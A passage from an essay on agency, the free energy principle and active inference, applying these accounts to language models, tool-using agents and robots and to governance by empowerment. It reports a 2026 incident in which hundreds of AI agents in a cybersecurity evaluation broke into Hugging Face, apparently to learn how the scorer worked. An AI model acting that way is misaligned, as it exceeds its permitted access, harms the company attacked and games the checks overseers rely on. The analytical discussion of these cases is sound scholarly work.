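Having a model of this kind still falls far short of agency, because the retuning controller has no more control over its set point than the ordinary one does.

### Is a statistical boundary a real one?

If the generative model can belong to the observer's description, so can the boundary. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that the literature uses "Markov blanket" for two different things. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for a property of variables in a statistical model, but Friston and others use it for physical boundaries such as a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues call these Pearl blankets and Friston blankets,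 and object that researchers move from the first to the second without an argument.

They use a textbook example about a burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement in a house. Movement or a power surge can set off the alarm, and two neighbours phone the owner if they hear it. In a graph of these influences, the Markov blanket of the movement consists of its causes (the burglar and the cat), its effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the power surge). Once the owner knows about all four, she learns nothing more from the phone calls about whether anything moved. Yet nobody would say that the four form a boundary around the movement.

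The blanket also depends on how detailed the model is. If the modeller adds the motion detector's signal, which comes between the movement and the alarm, the blanket becomes the burglar, the cat and the signal. It no longer includes the power surge, although nothing in the house has changed.

Bruineberg and colleagues accordingly separate two research programmes. In "inference with a model", scientists use a model to learn about a system. In "inference within a model", the system itself infers what lies beyond its blanket. Only the second could tell us where an agent ends, and they argue that it needs philosophical premises that the success of the mathematics cannot establish. A commentary on their article, *There is no "inference within a model"*, is more pessimistic, arguing that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling whether the mind extends beyond the body.

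In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) reply to the general charge that the theory mistakes its map for the territory. They distinguish the scientist's model, which covers the whole system and its surroundings, from the way the inside of a particle tracks the outside. They argue that the theory doesn't confuse the two because it is a map of the parts of the world that behave as if they were maps. They say that a particle need not literally perform inference, and that "what is at stake is an 'as if' description". Nor does the particle need to encode the generative model.

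This is a good reply to the charge of confusion, but anyone who gives it must accept the objection about the governor. If the theory is only that systems behave as if they infer, it cannot be used to show that some of them actually infer. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) repeats the defence and grants that mistaking the model for the world "remains possible in principle".

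Ramstead and colleagues add that the description is symmetrical. Inside and outside track each other across the blanket, so a particle's environment is also an agent that models the particle. On this view, a room and its thermostat model each other. The view is consistent, but it gives up the asymmetry that Barandiaran and colleagues require, so we cannot use the blanket alone to tell which side is the agent.

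Ramstead and colleagues also argue that the theory is more than one description among many, because it is equivalent to maximum entropy, a standard method for choosing the model that assumes as little as possible beyond what is known. If we know nothing about a die, for example, the method gives each face a probability of one sixth. But such a model is optimal relative to the modeller's knowledge. They themselves say that results about a real system depend mostly on the particular model, and that when a model fails, the fault usually lies in how scientists applied the principle.

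Seth and colleagues prefer a middle position. A scientist can start by treating a Markov blanket as just a tool, then add details about how the boundary works, such as the chemistry a cell uses to build its membrane. The more specifically the model describes mechanisms, the more information it gives about the world. This seems right, but much of the evidence that the boundary is real then comes from the added chemistry.

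### How many systems does the mathematics cover?

Other critics have argued that the free energy description fits much less than its proponents claimed, whereas the objection so far assumes that it fits almost everything. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai showed that different papers define Markov blankets in ways that are not equivalent. They also gave counterexamples to the result meant to connect blankets with inference in Friston's original argument, though they did not conclude that the general idea was hopeless.

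In *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?* (2022), Miguel Aguilera, Beren Millidge and colleagues tested the assumptions on very simple systems, with linear equations and weak coupling. They found that the required conditions held only for a narrow range of parameters, and only in systems without the asymmetries between perception and action that living things usually have.

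A thermostat shows one way the conditions can fail. Suppose its thermometer lags behind the room and a voltage in its controller lags behind the thermometer, as in the thermostat that turned out to be a strange particle, but the heater is disconnected. If the thermometer reads 20 degrees while the voltage still corresponds to 18, the reading has probably been rising, which suggests that the room is warmer than 20. The voltage therefore carries information about the room that the present reading does not, so inside and outside are not independent given the blanket. If the room's temperature drifts at random and returns to its average as quickly as the two parts of the device respond, the correlation between room temperature and voltage for a given reading is −0.58.

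Aguilera and colleagues also found a gap in the step from behaviour to inference. The original argument equates the change in a system's average state with the average of the changes in its state, but the two differ in the same device. Across all the moments when the reading is 4 degrees above its long-run average, the voltage averages 3 degrees above its own long-run average and is rising at an average of 1 degree per unit of time. The reading is on average steady at those moments, so a voltage that followed its average for each reading would be steady too.

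Friston and colleagues' path-based version of the theory avoids the first problem. It uses whole histories instead of states at one moment, and it does not require the system to have reached a steady state. Someone who knows the full history of the thermometer's readings can work out the voltage, so the voltage gives them no further information about the room. More generally, if internal and external states influence each other only through the blanket, their histories are independent given the blanket's history. This condition follows from which states influence which, so it holds for many more systems.

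Independence alone does not amount to inference, however, because one still has to assume the correspondence between internal and external paths that is interpreted as belief. The wider coverage also readmits the stones and thermostats that a narrower theory might have excluded. The technical criticism and the objection about the governor thus raise opposite problems. The theory is not the general account it is meant to be if its description fits few systems, but if the description fits nearly all systems, we learn little about any one of them from the fact that it fits.

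Some proponents accept the second option. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the principle "(almost) tautological", though it adds that the principle may be testable insofar as its postulates refer to a specific class of real systems. A near-tautology can be very useful in building models, but it cannot separate agents from everything else.

### Does the system have anything at stake?

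A third group of critics thinks the theory leaves out what makes organisms agents. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argued this in *Laying down a forking path* (2022) from the enactive approach, which explains mind by how living things produce and maintain themselves. In their view, a Markov blanket only separates variables and does not capture operational closure, in which processes sustain one another and so keep a living system distinct from its surroundings.

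They also object that organisms change what they can sense and do, as a tadpole does when it grows legs and lungs. The usual equations start from a fixed list of sensory, active and internal states, governed by fixed laws. The path-based version partly answers this objection because it does not need a steady state, but it still needs a fixed list. One could list the legs from the start as inactive, but only because we already know how tadpoles develop.

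In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), the philosopher Kathryn Nave traces an organism's purposes to its need to keep rebuilding itself from parts that break down. A theory that describes organisms as things that remain in their characteristic states takes for granted the persistence they have to achieve.

The governor's balance angle ψ₀ appears in the equations as a prior expectation, and so would a bacterium's preferred acidity. But only the bacterium is harmed by deviating from its norm, since strong acid kills it. The mathematics gives both norms the same form regardless of what maintains them. As Gottwald and Braun point out, the theory's biological content has to come from outside the mathematics.

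Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese replied in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) that it is too early to call the free energy principle and the enactive approach incompatible. They accept that the free energy principle needs the enactive approach to explain why anything matters to a system. They also argue that enactive theorists need a formal way to model autonomy and adaptation, which active inference can provide.

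That division of labour seems reasonable, and it answers the claim that the mathematics cannot be used for living agents. It also means that free energy alone does not distinguish an agent from a regulator. A modeller would have to add the processes by which the organism maintains itself and show that they break down when its norms are violated. Those additions would account for the difference between the bacterium and the governor.

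### When does a system earn the description?

Even an as-if description can be better or worse. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor ask when we may interpret a system's states as beliefs. They propose an interpretation map, which assigns each physical state a probability distribution over hidden states of the world. The map is acceptable only if the assigned beliefs update according to Bayes' rule as the physical state changes.

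A mechanical counter that adds one for each head and subtracts one for each tail illustrates the idea. Suppose the coin comes up heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at first. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each tail halves them. We can therefore interpret a count of n as odds of 2ⁿ to 1, and this interpretation stays consistent after any number of tosses. If the counter jams at 5, the interpretation fails, because another head should double the odds to 64 to 1, but the count still corresponds to 32 to 1.

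Few systems fail the requirement, although it rules out many interpretations of any given system. A stone passes if we interpret it as having beliefs about something on which its surroundings provide no evidence. Bayes' rule then never requires those beliefs to change, so we can assign the same belief to every state of the stone. In 2022, Biehl and Virgo extended the approach to goals by requiring that a system's actions be the best ones given its beliefs and goal. The stone still passes if we assign it a goal that no action affects. They define an agent as a system together with an interpretation, so their account still includes the observer.

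Interpretation maps are more useful for comparing the substance of the interpretations that systems support. The counter supports an interpretation in which its states stand for many different degrees of belief, while the stone's trivial interpretation has only one degree of belief. Some interpretation is always available, but interpretations might differ in how much they have to get right.

Horibe and Suzuki look for agency in how the system works. In their account, an agent compresses its many microscopic states into a few variables of its own, and these variables in turn constrain what its parts do. Such a system can anticipate a state and fail to reach it, and they call the difference between the anticipated and actual states the internal gap. *E. coli* normally swims towards sugars and amino acids, but it turns back when the concentration becomes high enough to threaten its balance of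 water or acidity. They interpret this reversal as a response to an internal gap.

Horibe and Suzuki's external gap lies between a system's own dynamics and an observer's as-if model of them. The gap would remain even if the model predicted the system perfectly, because the predictions would not show whether the system generated its own constraints or a designer imposed them. Only a system that generates its own constraints counts as an agent.

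On this account, a rolling stone has no internal variables that guide it, and the governor's arm angle constrains the valve but does not compress information. A Braitenberg vehicle, a simple cart whose sensors drive its wheels, looks purposeful only to observers. The bacterium has minimal agency, and human beings have the most.

This account usefully separates agency from success. An anxious person who keeps predicting threats that never come still anticipates and tries to regulate, so she remains an agent, even though a measure based only on results would rank her below a working thermostat.

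The evidence that a system generates its own constraints is weaker. Horibe and Suzuki cite fruit flies that lived in darkness for 1,400 generations, whose visual systems regressed and whose light-receptor genes acquired disabling mutations. The lineage changed, but no individual fly reorganised itself in response to the dark. Their verdict on the governor is also open to dispute, since the angle of its arms sums up the effect of countless steam molecules in a single number. The distinction between the governor and the bacterium rests mainly on where the goal comes from, as it does for Barandiaran and colleagues.

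### Does a scale have to start above zero?

Horibe and Suzuki call their account a spectrum, but the stone and the governor have no agency on it. Agency can come in degrees without everything having some, although many discussions of graded agency infer the second claim from the first. People's savings also come in degrees, differing by as little as a penny, and some people have none. On the measures already described, the agent in the maze has zero empowerment once it has entered an arm, and a thermostat stuck in the "on" position scores zero for keeping a room comfortable.

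A series of small steps from a stone to a person does not mean that the stone has some agency, just as an embryo's gradual development does not mean that the egg is an agent. Small differences can also add up to a sharp change in what a system can do. Consider a set of molecules that help to make one another. If each produces an average of 0.99 replacements before it breaks down, the set dies out, and a single molecule leads to about 100 molecules in total, including itself. If each produces 1.01, the set can grow for as long as its supplies last, reaching about 2.7 times its original size after 100 generations. The replacement rate varies continuously, but self-maintenance has a threshold at a rate of 1. If agency requires self-maintenance, it could also have a threshold, with degrees of agency above it.

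Because free energy descriptions can apply to everything, the idea that everything has some agency may look more plausible than it is. If one can describe every particle as inferring, that description applies as fully to a stone as to a person. Differences in degree of agency come from other properties, such as how far ahead a system plans or how many outcomes it can bring about, and any of these can be zero.

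This helps with an apparent conflict in the theory's literature. In 2022 Friston and colleagues wrote of dissolving "bright lines", and in 2023 of drawing "a bright line". The two are consistent if the first concerns the equations and the second concerns the systems they describe. The same equations can cover pendulums, cells and people without a break, but a system either evaluates the consequences of its possible actions before choosing one or does not.

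However, the line can be a fact about the system only if the evaluation is too. A look-up table and a planner might move a paddle in the same way, and on a purely as-if reading an observer could describe either as comparing futures. To put them on different sides of the line, we have to claim that the planner contains states that stand for the results of actions it has not taken, and that its choice would change if someone altered those states. Ramstead and colleagues make no such claim in their defence, since they allow a generative model that the system does not encode. Proponents can use that defence for the principle that covers everything, but they need a stronger claim about mechanisms to say that one system plans and another only reacts.

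## How much agency do today's AI systems have on these accounts?

To say that one system plans and another only reacts, we need to know something about their internal states. AI systems are convenient to study because researchers can record every number inside a neural network, change some of them and see what the network does next, far more precisely than they could in a mouse. Even so, active inference researchers disagree about whether the best-known AI systems act at all.

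Most of these systems are built around a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. To write, it picks a token according to its predictions, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A chat assistant is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer users. A tool-using agent can also run programs, search the web or edit files.

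### Is predicting text a way of acting?

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and colleagues argue that generative AI is passive. An organism's generative model has to predict and control what the organism will sense as a result of its own movements, so every action tests the model. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and nothing it does during this training changes which text it gets next. Pezzulo and colleagues think intervening in the world is essential to genuine understanding.

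Whether a system acts or only observes affects what it can learn about causes. Someone can't tell from records of umbrellas and rain whether umbrellas bring rain, but can find out by opening one on a dry day. A language model can still learn a good deal about causes without performing experiments, because it can read thousands of reports of experiments that people have done. It has less chance to learn what its own actions would do, which a planner needs to know.

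Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, reply that the passivity of language models is "mostly a matter of degree". They treat a model's outputs as the active states of a Markov blanket. These outputs affect the world when they appear on web pages, when users carry out plans a model suggested, when other software takes them as input, and when people pick up ideas from them. Some of the resulting changes end up in the text that developers use to train later models. On this view, the loop from action back to perception exists but was very slow in 2023, when new model generations came out only about once a year.

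Kulveit and colleagues expected the loop to tighten. Developers might train new models on web pages written by older ones or on conversations with users, or might update a model continuously as people responded to it. Kulveit and colleagues predicted that a tighter loop would make language models more like agents, and that the models would learn to change the world to fit their predictions even if nobody intended this.

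One can doubt that last step, because ordinary training only adjusts a model to fit the pages it receives. Suppose that earlier versions of a model wrote 30% of the web pages on some subject, and that the new version predicts these pages with an average surprisal of 2 nats per token instead of 3. Its overall average falls from 3 to 2.7, but training doesn't reward the earlier versions for having written the pages, so it doesn't teach the model to fill the web with predictable text. The prediction is more plausible for reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that later led to good results.

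Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, are more sceptical, although both work at the Active Inference Institute. They call a system "agentic" if it gives the impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, and "agential" if it produces and maintains itself. A tool that follows fixed instructions and gives no impression of agency is neither. Language-model agents are agentic, but only organisms are currently agential.

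Gardner and Baulin argue that a language model only transforms large arrays of numbers, so words like "planning" add nothing to the mathematical description. This argument is too broad, since a description of a brain as ions crossing membranes would not mention planning either. They also report the criticism that language models have no goals apart from the prompts they receive. That is a better reason to doubt that the models are agents, but it concerns where a system's goals come from, and a soldier who follows orders still acts. Gardner and Baulin do apply their standards consistently, since they also object to active inference's own talk of beliefs and preferences.

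### What has changed since 2023?

A tool-using agent sees the results of its actions. If it changes a program and runs a test, any error message becomes part of its input, and it can change the program again. This fits Chen and Prokopenko's four steps. The files are the state of the world, the error message is the sensory state, the text so far is the memory, and the next command is the action. So the objection that language models cannot perceive the effects of their actions no longer applies to these systems, at least within a task. However, the loop alone does not imply much agency, because a thermostat has one too.

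Developers now also train many models with reinforcement learning, giving them tasks to carry out in software and strengthening whatever behavior led to a good score. These models learn partly by acting, which weakens the contrast that Pezzulo and colleagues drew. But developers choose the tasks and how they are scored, and most of the actions take place in software, whereas Pezzulo and colleagues have in mind bodily engagement with the world. A model's parameters also usually stay fixed after release, so an agent may correct a mistake during one task and repeat it the next day unless it has kept notes.

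These systems can also complete much longer tasks than earlier models could. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives one of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that its current tasks do not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it does not consider its June figures for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, robust.

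The time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how much agency a system has. A spreadsheet can add up in a second what would take a bookkeeper a week. The time horizon also doesn't show how far ahead a model plans, because an agent can finish a long task by fixing one error after another, much as a planarian fragment might rebuild its body without any temporal depth. And the goal comes from whoever sets the task. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) suggests using task length as a proxy, but only for goal complexity, one of its four dimensions of agency.

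Long tasks also give an agent more opportunities to do things nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

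If METR is right about the motive, the agents were looking for information that would help them with an assigned task, as the rat in the maze does when it visits the cue. This is good evidence that such systems can choose means nobody specified, but weaker evidence that they have goals of their own, because learning how the scorer works is useful to any system that tries to get a good score. Acting against an owner's wishes is not a sign of greater agency, since a miswired thermostat does that too.

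### Do language models represent what they will do later?

A better test of planning is to alter an internal state that stands for a later result. Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller chat models, writes rhyming couplets. They found states that stood for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before the model had begun the second line. A model that considered only the next word would not look for a rhyme until it reached the end of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" state, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted a state for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to that word.

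This is much stronger evidence of planning than a good couplet would be, because changing the model's representation of a later word changed the words before it. It also resembles intentional behaviour as Friston and colleagues defined it, since the model seems to work backwards from an intended end. They wrote that an "unexplainable neural network" could not act intentionally, but experiments like this one make such networks a little more explainable. However, the planning horizon is a single line of verse, and the model only has to anticipate its own words. The experiment doesn't show that the model can predict how anything else will respond to those words.

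In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens, David Abel and colleagues prove a more general result. If an agent does well at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out how its actions affect the environment by offering it carefully selected pairs of goals and seeing which it pursues.

For example, suppose an agent will try a door ten times and must first choose whether its goal is for the door to open more than k times or at most k times. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, "more than k" is the better choice when k is 6, since it comes true 65% of the time. When k is 7, "at most k" is better, since it comes true 62% of the time. An agent that switches from "more than k" to "at most k" between 6 and 7 must have information about how often the door opens. An agent that switches between 4 and 5 behaves as if the probability were 0.5.

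The theorem suggests that a very capable agent needs some information about the consequences of its actions. It doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, and real language models may not be general enough to satisfy its assumptions. It also doesn't distinguish a planner from an enormous look-up table, because an observer could extract the same probabilities from the table's entries. Researchers still have to intervene on an agent's internal states, as Lindsey and colleagues did, to show that it uses its model when it chooses.

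Good predictions can also come from a poor model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets, which it learned to predict well. When they trained it further to calculate the forces on the planets, it didn't recover Newton's law of gravity, and the laws its answers implied differed from one sample of data to another. A tool-using agent might similarly predict what its usual commands will do without having a model that holds up in unusual circumstances.

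In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt, Cristina Garbacea and colleagues studied whether language models fully use their abilities. They gave models tasks, such as building with blocks, that combined gathering information, thinking and carrying out a plan. They also tested the component abilities separately to estimate how well each model could do if it applied them fully. If random choices would score 20, a model's abilities would allow it to score 80, and it actually scores 65, it has achieved three quarters of the possible improvement over random choices.

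Most of the Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested did less than their abilities allowed, and encouraging them in the prompt helped only moderately. Differences between models were fairly consistent across tasks. The experiment usefully distinguishes a model's goal-directedness from its performance, which the time horizon does not. But it measures only how fully a model pursues a goal given by a researcher, and the models are now well over a year old.

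### What would a robot built on active inference add?

If language models fall short because they lack bodies, or because developers choose their rewards, one response is to build agents on active inference from the start. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* makes an engineering case for this. It says robots still lag so far behind people that a team of toddlers would probably beat the world's best humanoid football robots. A robot has to act before a deadline, its sensors deliver data at irregular intervals, and its battery runs down. The paper proposes splitting the calculation of free energy into many small local steps, so that the robot can stop calculating at any time and use its best answer so far. It illustrates the design with a robot football team but does not compare its performance with that of existing methods.

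*Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (Hashash, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from simulated driving. The paper starts from real failures, such as the robotaxis that stopped in the middle of junctions in San Francisco in December 2025 after a power cut knocked out the traffic lights. Its agent normally follows a driving policy learned by reinforcement learning. When the agent's predictions fail, it uses a model of the world to reason about what to do and adjusts the policy. In the simulation, it coped better with unforeseen situations than two reinforcement learning methods, and its inference was more than 36% more efficient.

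They describe the agent as having two objectives, its assigned task and survival. Survival here means staying in a steady state with its surroundings by keeping prediction errors low. That is a useful aim for a car, but it is not what Barandiaran and colleagues mean by a norm that arises from a system's own organisation. A car could predict the road perfectly while its brakes wore out, and someone else would have to replace them.

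We also can't tell from the label "active inference" how a robot chooses its actions. In 2020 Corrado Pezzato, Riccardo Ferrari and Carlos Hernández Corbato used free energy minimisation to control a real robot arm. The arm moved its joints to positions the researchers had set, without comparing policies, so it was more like a thermostat than like the rat in the maze.

Some proponents think that active inference could free AI systems from goals that people assign, but people may still have to specify the systems' preferences. *The Missing Reward* (2025) proposes replacing the rewards that people design with the minimisation of free energy, so that exploration and goal-seeking both follow from the agent's "own world model and preferences". If an agent has no preference among outcomes, minimising expected free energy only leads it to seek information. For a robot to deliver parcels, an engineer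 has to make delivered parcels a preferred outcome, which directs the robot's behaviour much as a reward would.

*The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese's reply to enactive critics, suggests that minimising expected free energy could be an artificial agent's intrinsic norm, in the sense that the agent uses it to evaluate its own actions. But two robots can both follow this norm while one prefers a clean floor and the other a dirty one, so what each tries to achieve depends on the preferences someone gave it. The paper also considers the objection that a model of an autonomous agent may lack autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. If autonomy requires a body that has to keep itself going, improving an AI system's software will not make it autonomous.

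### Four systems and five criteria

Philosophers who write about artificial agency also tend to treat it as having several dimensions or forms. Patrick Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), argues that systems which learn by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Those that also use a model of their environment to search through possible futures can do something that could reasonably be called acting for reasons. Neither form requires a living body. Dung hopes his five-part profile will help answer whether agency can contribute to an AI system's moral status and when such a system might seek power. The answers may depend on different parts of the profile. For example, long-term planning seems more relevant to seeking power than to moral status.

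The table applies five criteria from the theories in this debate. The bare predictor is a language model that predicts the next token and stops. The robot can plan, unlike the 2020 arm. "E" marks an entry based on evidence from an experiment or from how the system works, and "J" marks a judgement.

| Criterion | Bare next-token predictor | Chat assistant | Tool-using agent | Planning robot built on active inference |
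|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | No (E) | Yes, through the user's replies (E) | Yes, through the results of its commands (E) | Yes, through its sensors (E) |
| Model of its own actions' consequences | Probably not, though it may model what the text describes (J) | For its own wording, in one model (E); for users' reactions, probably (J) | Probably, but of uneven quality (J) | Yes, its generative model includes them (E) |
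| Temporal depth | Unclear (J) | At least a line of verse, in one model (E) | Probably more, but task length doesn't show how much (J) | As many steps as its designers allow (E) |
| Preferences not assigned from outside | No (J) | No, they come from training and instructions (J) | Not its final goals, but it can choose some subgoals (J) | No, its designers specify them (E) |
| Self-maintenance | No (E) | No (E) | No (E) | No, even if it can recharge its battery (E) |

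Whether these systems count as agents depends on which row's criterion one uses. If a closed loop is enough, all of them except the bare predictor are agents, and so is a thermostat. If an agent has to compare possible futures, as Friston proposed in 2018, the robot qualifies, the tool-using agent probably does, and the thermostat doesn't. If an agent has to maintain itself, none of the four systems qualifies, though a bacterium does. Advances in AI between 2023 and 2026 changed the first three rows a good deal and the last hardly at all, so people with the same facts can reasonably disagree about whether AI systems have become more like agents.

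The robot has more entries marked "E" than the tool-using agent because its designers wrote its model in a form they can read, whereas nobody wrote the tool-using agent's model. This doesn't show that the robot has more agency. A robot that plans two moves ahead in a toy maze would get much the same entries, though it can do far less than an agent that completes a day's programming.

Experiments could replace some of the judgements. Suppose that researchers tell a tool-using agent that the "archive" folder now empties itself every night and, in a separate part of the text, that a backup command writes to that folder. The agent then has to combine the two facts and cannot just follow a warning about the command. If it models the consequences of its actions, it should stop relying on the command before it has lost any files. This experiment would be similar to making food unpleasant for a rat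 while it is away from the lever, and close to Kenton and colleagues' test for agents.

### A profile in place of a yes or no

For many practical purposes, people don't need to decide whether an AI system is really an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, without requiring them to have mental states like a person's. Their autonomy scale, adapted from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, runs from a system that can act only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates to one that needs no oversight. Goal complexity runs from having no goal to breaking down complicated goals and generating new ones without limit.

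The dimensions call for different precautions. More autonomy means less frequent or weaker supervision, so regulators might require more thorough testing beforehand. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that full autonomy is undesirable unless a system is well aligned with human aims, has limited capabilities and cannot affect much. If the dimensions were combined into a single score, an agent that works unsupervised in a simulation and one that needs approval before every move in a chemical plant might get the same total but need very different safeguards.

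Of the four dimensions, efficacy depends most on context. A financial adviser that can only recommend trades has less of it than one that can execute them, even if both use the same language model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore rate efficacy from 0 to 5 by combining how much a system can change with the kind of environment it acts in. Slight influence in a physical environment, moderate influence through human intermediaries and near-total control of a simulation are all level 3. These cases are hardly equivalent, since a clumsy robot can injure someone, while a simulation can usually be restarted. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scheme as initial guidance and accept that its weights may need adjusting.

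The scheme has a more serious gap when applied to agents like those in the 2026 incident. It distinguishes simulated environments, environments that the system can influence only through people, and physical environments in which it handles tangible objects. An agent that changes files on another company's computers fits none of these categories, because its effects are real and may be irreversible, it needs no human intermediary, and it handles no tangible objects. Tool-using agents do most of their work in this kind of environment, so it probably needs its own category.

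Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also mention empowerment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as a possible measure of impact. They would call a value below about a third constrained, a value up to two thirds intermediate and anything higher comprehensive. The maze agent's empowerment, divided by its maximum of 1.585 bits, starts at 0.63, which is intermediate, and reaches 1 when the agent has read the cue. The agent would then have "comprehensive" impact, although it can only choose among three moves in a toy maze. The rescaled value no longer shows how much there is to control, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

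### Should controls depend on empowerment?

Wilson and colleagues go further and propose that people's control of a system has to move from the outside to the inside as the system's empowerment rises. In their view, a system with zero empowerment responds only to external controls such as physical constraints. One with intermediate empowerment also responds to attempts to shape its preferences. A system with maximum empowerment needs "internalist" governance, meaning social, normative or other input that works through its own model of the world.

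The idea behind this proposal is reasonable. If a system can find many ways to reach a goal, blocking one may achieve little, and changing the goal may work better. Levin's axis of persuadability rests on a similar idea. But Wilson and colleagues give the proposal only a paragraph, and they didn't apply any of the controls to the agent in their maze.

The maze also shows why the rule would be hard to use. The agent's empowerment depends on where it is, so a single move would change the recommended form of governance even though the agent's preferences and way of choosing stay the same. A regulator would need a score for the system as a whole.

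External controls work even when the agent's empowerment is highest. If someone blocks the arm with the cheese after the agent has read the cue, the agent can't get the cheese, whatever it knows. Its empowerment falls from 1.585 bits to 1 because it has two distinguishable actions instead of three. Restricting what a system can do is therefore a direct way to lower its empowerment. High empowerment may be a sign that the existing restrictions are too loose, but it doesn't imply that restrictions have stopped working.

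Controlling a system through its preferences is harder when developers can't inspect them directly. In the maze, the preferences are a short list of probabilities that the modeller can read and edit. Developers can influence a language model through training and instructions, but they have no such list to check afterwards. If they misjudge what the training has produced, restrictions on the system's access to files, money or networks may be the only controls that still work. That is a reason to use both kinds of control on the most capable systems.

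Researchers could test the proposal by varying how many effective commands a tool-using agent has. At each level of empowerment, they could restrict the agent in some runs and change its instructions in others, then compare which control prevents more unwanted actions. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* provides a method for estimating empowerment from text interactions and applies it to language games and web browsing. Those estimates correlated strongly with task performance, so a test would have to separate empowerment from general ability. A more able agent might both have more options and follow instructions better.
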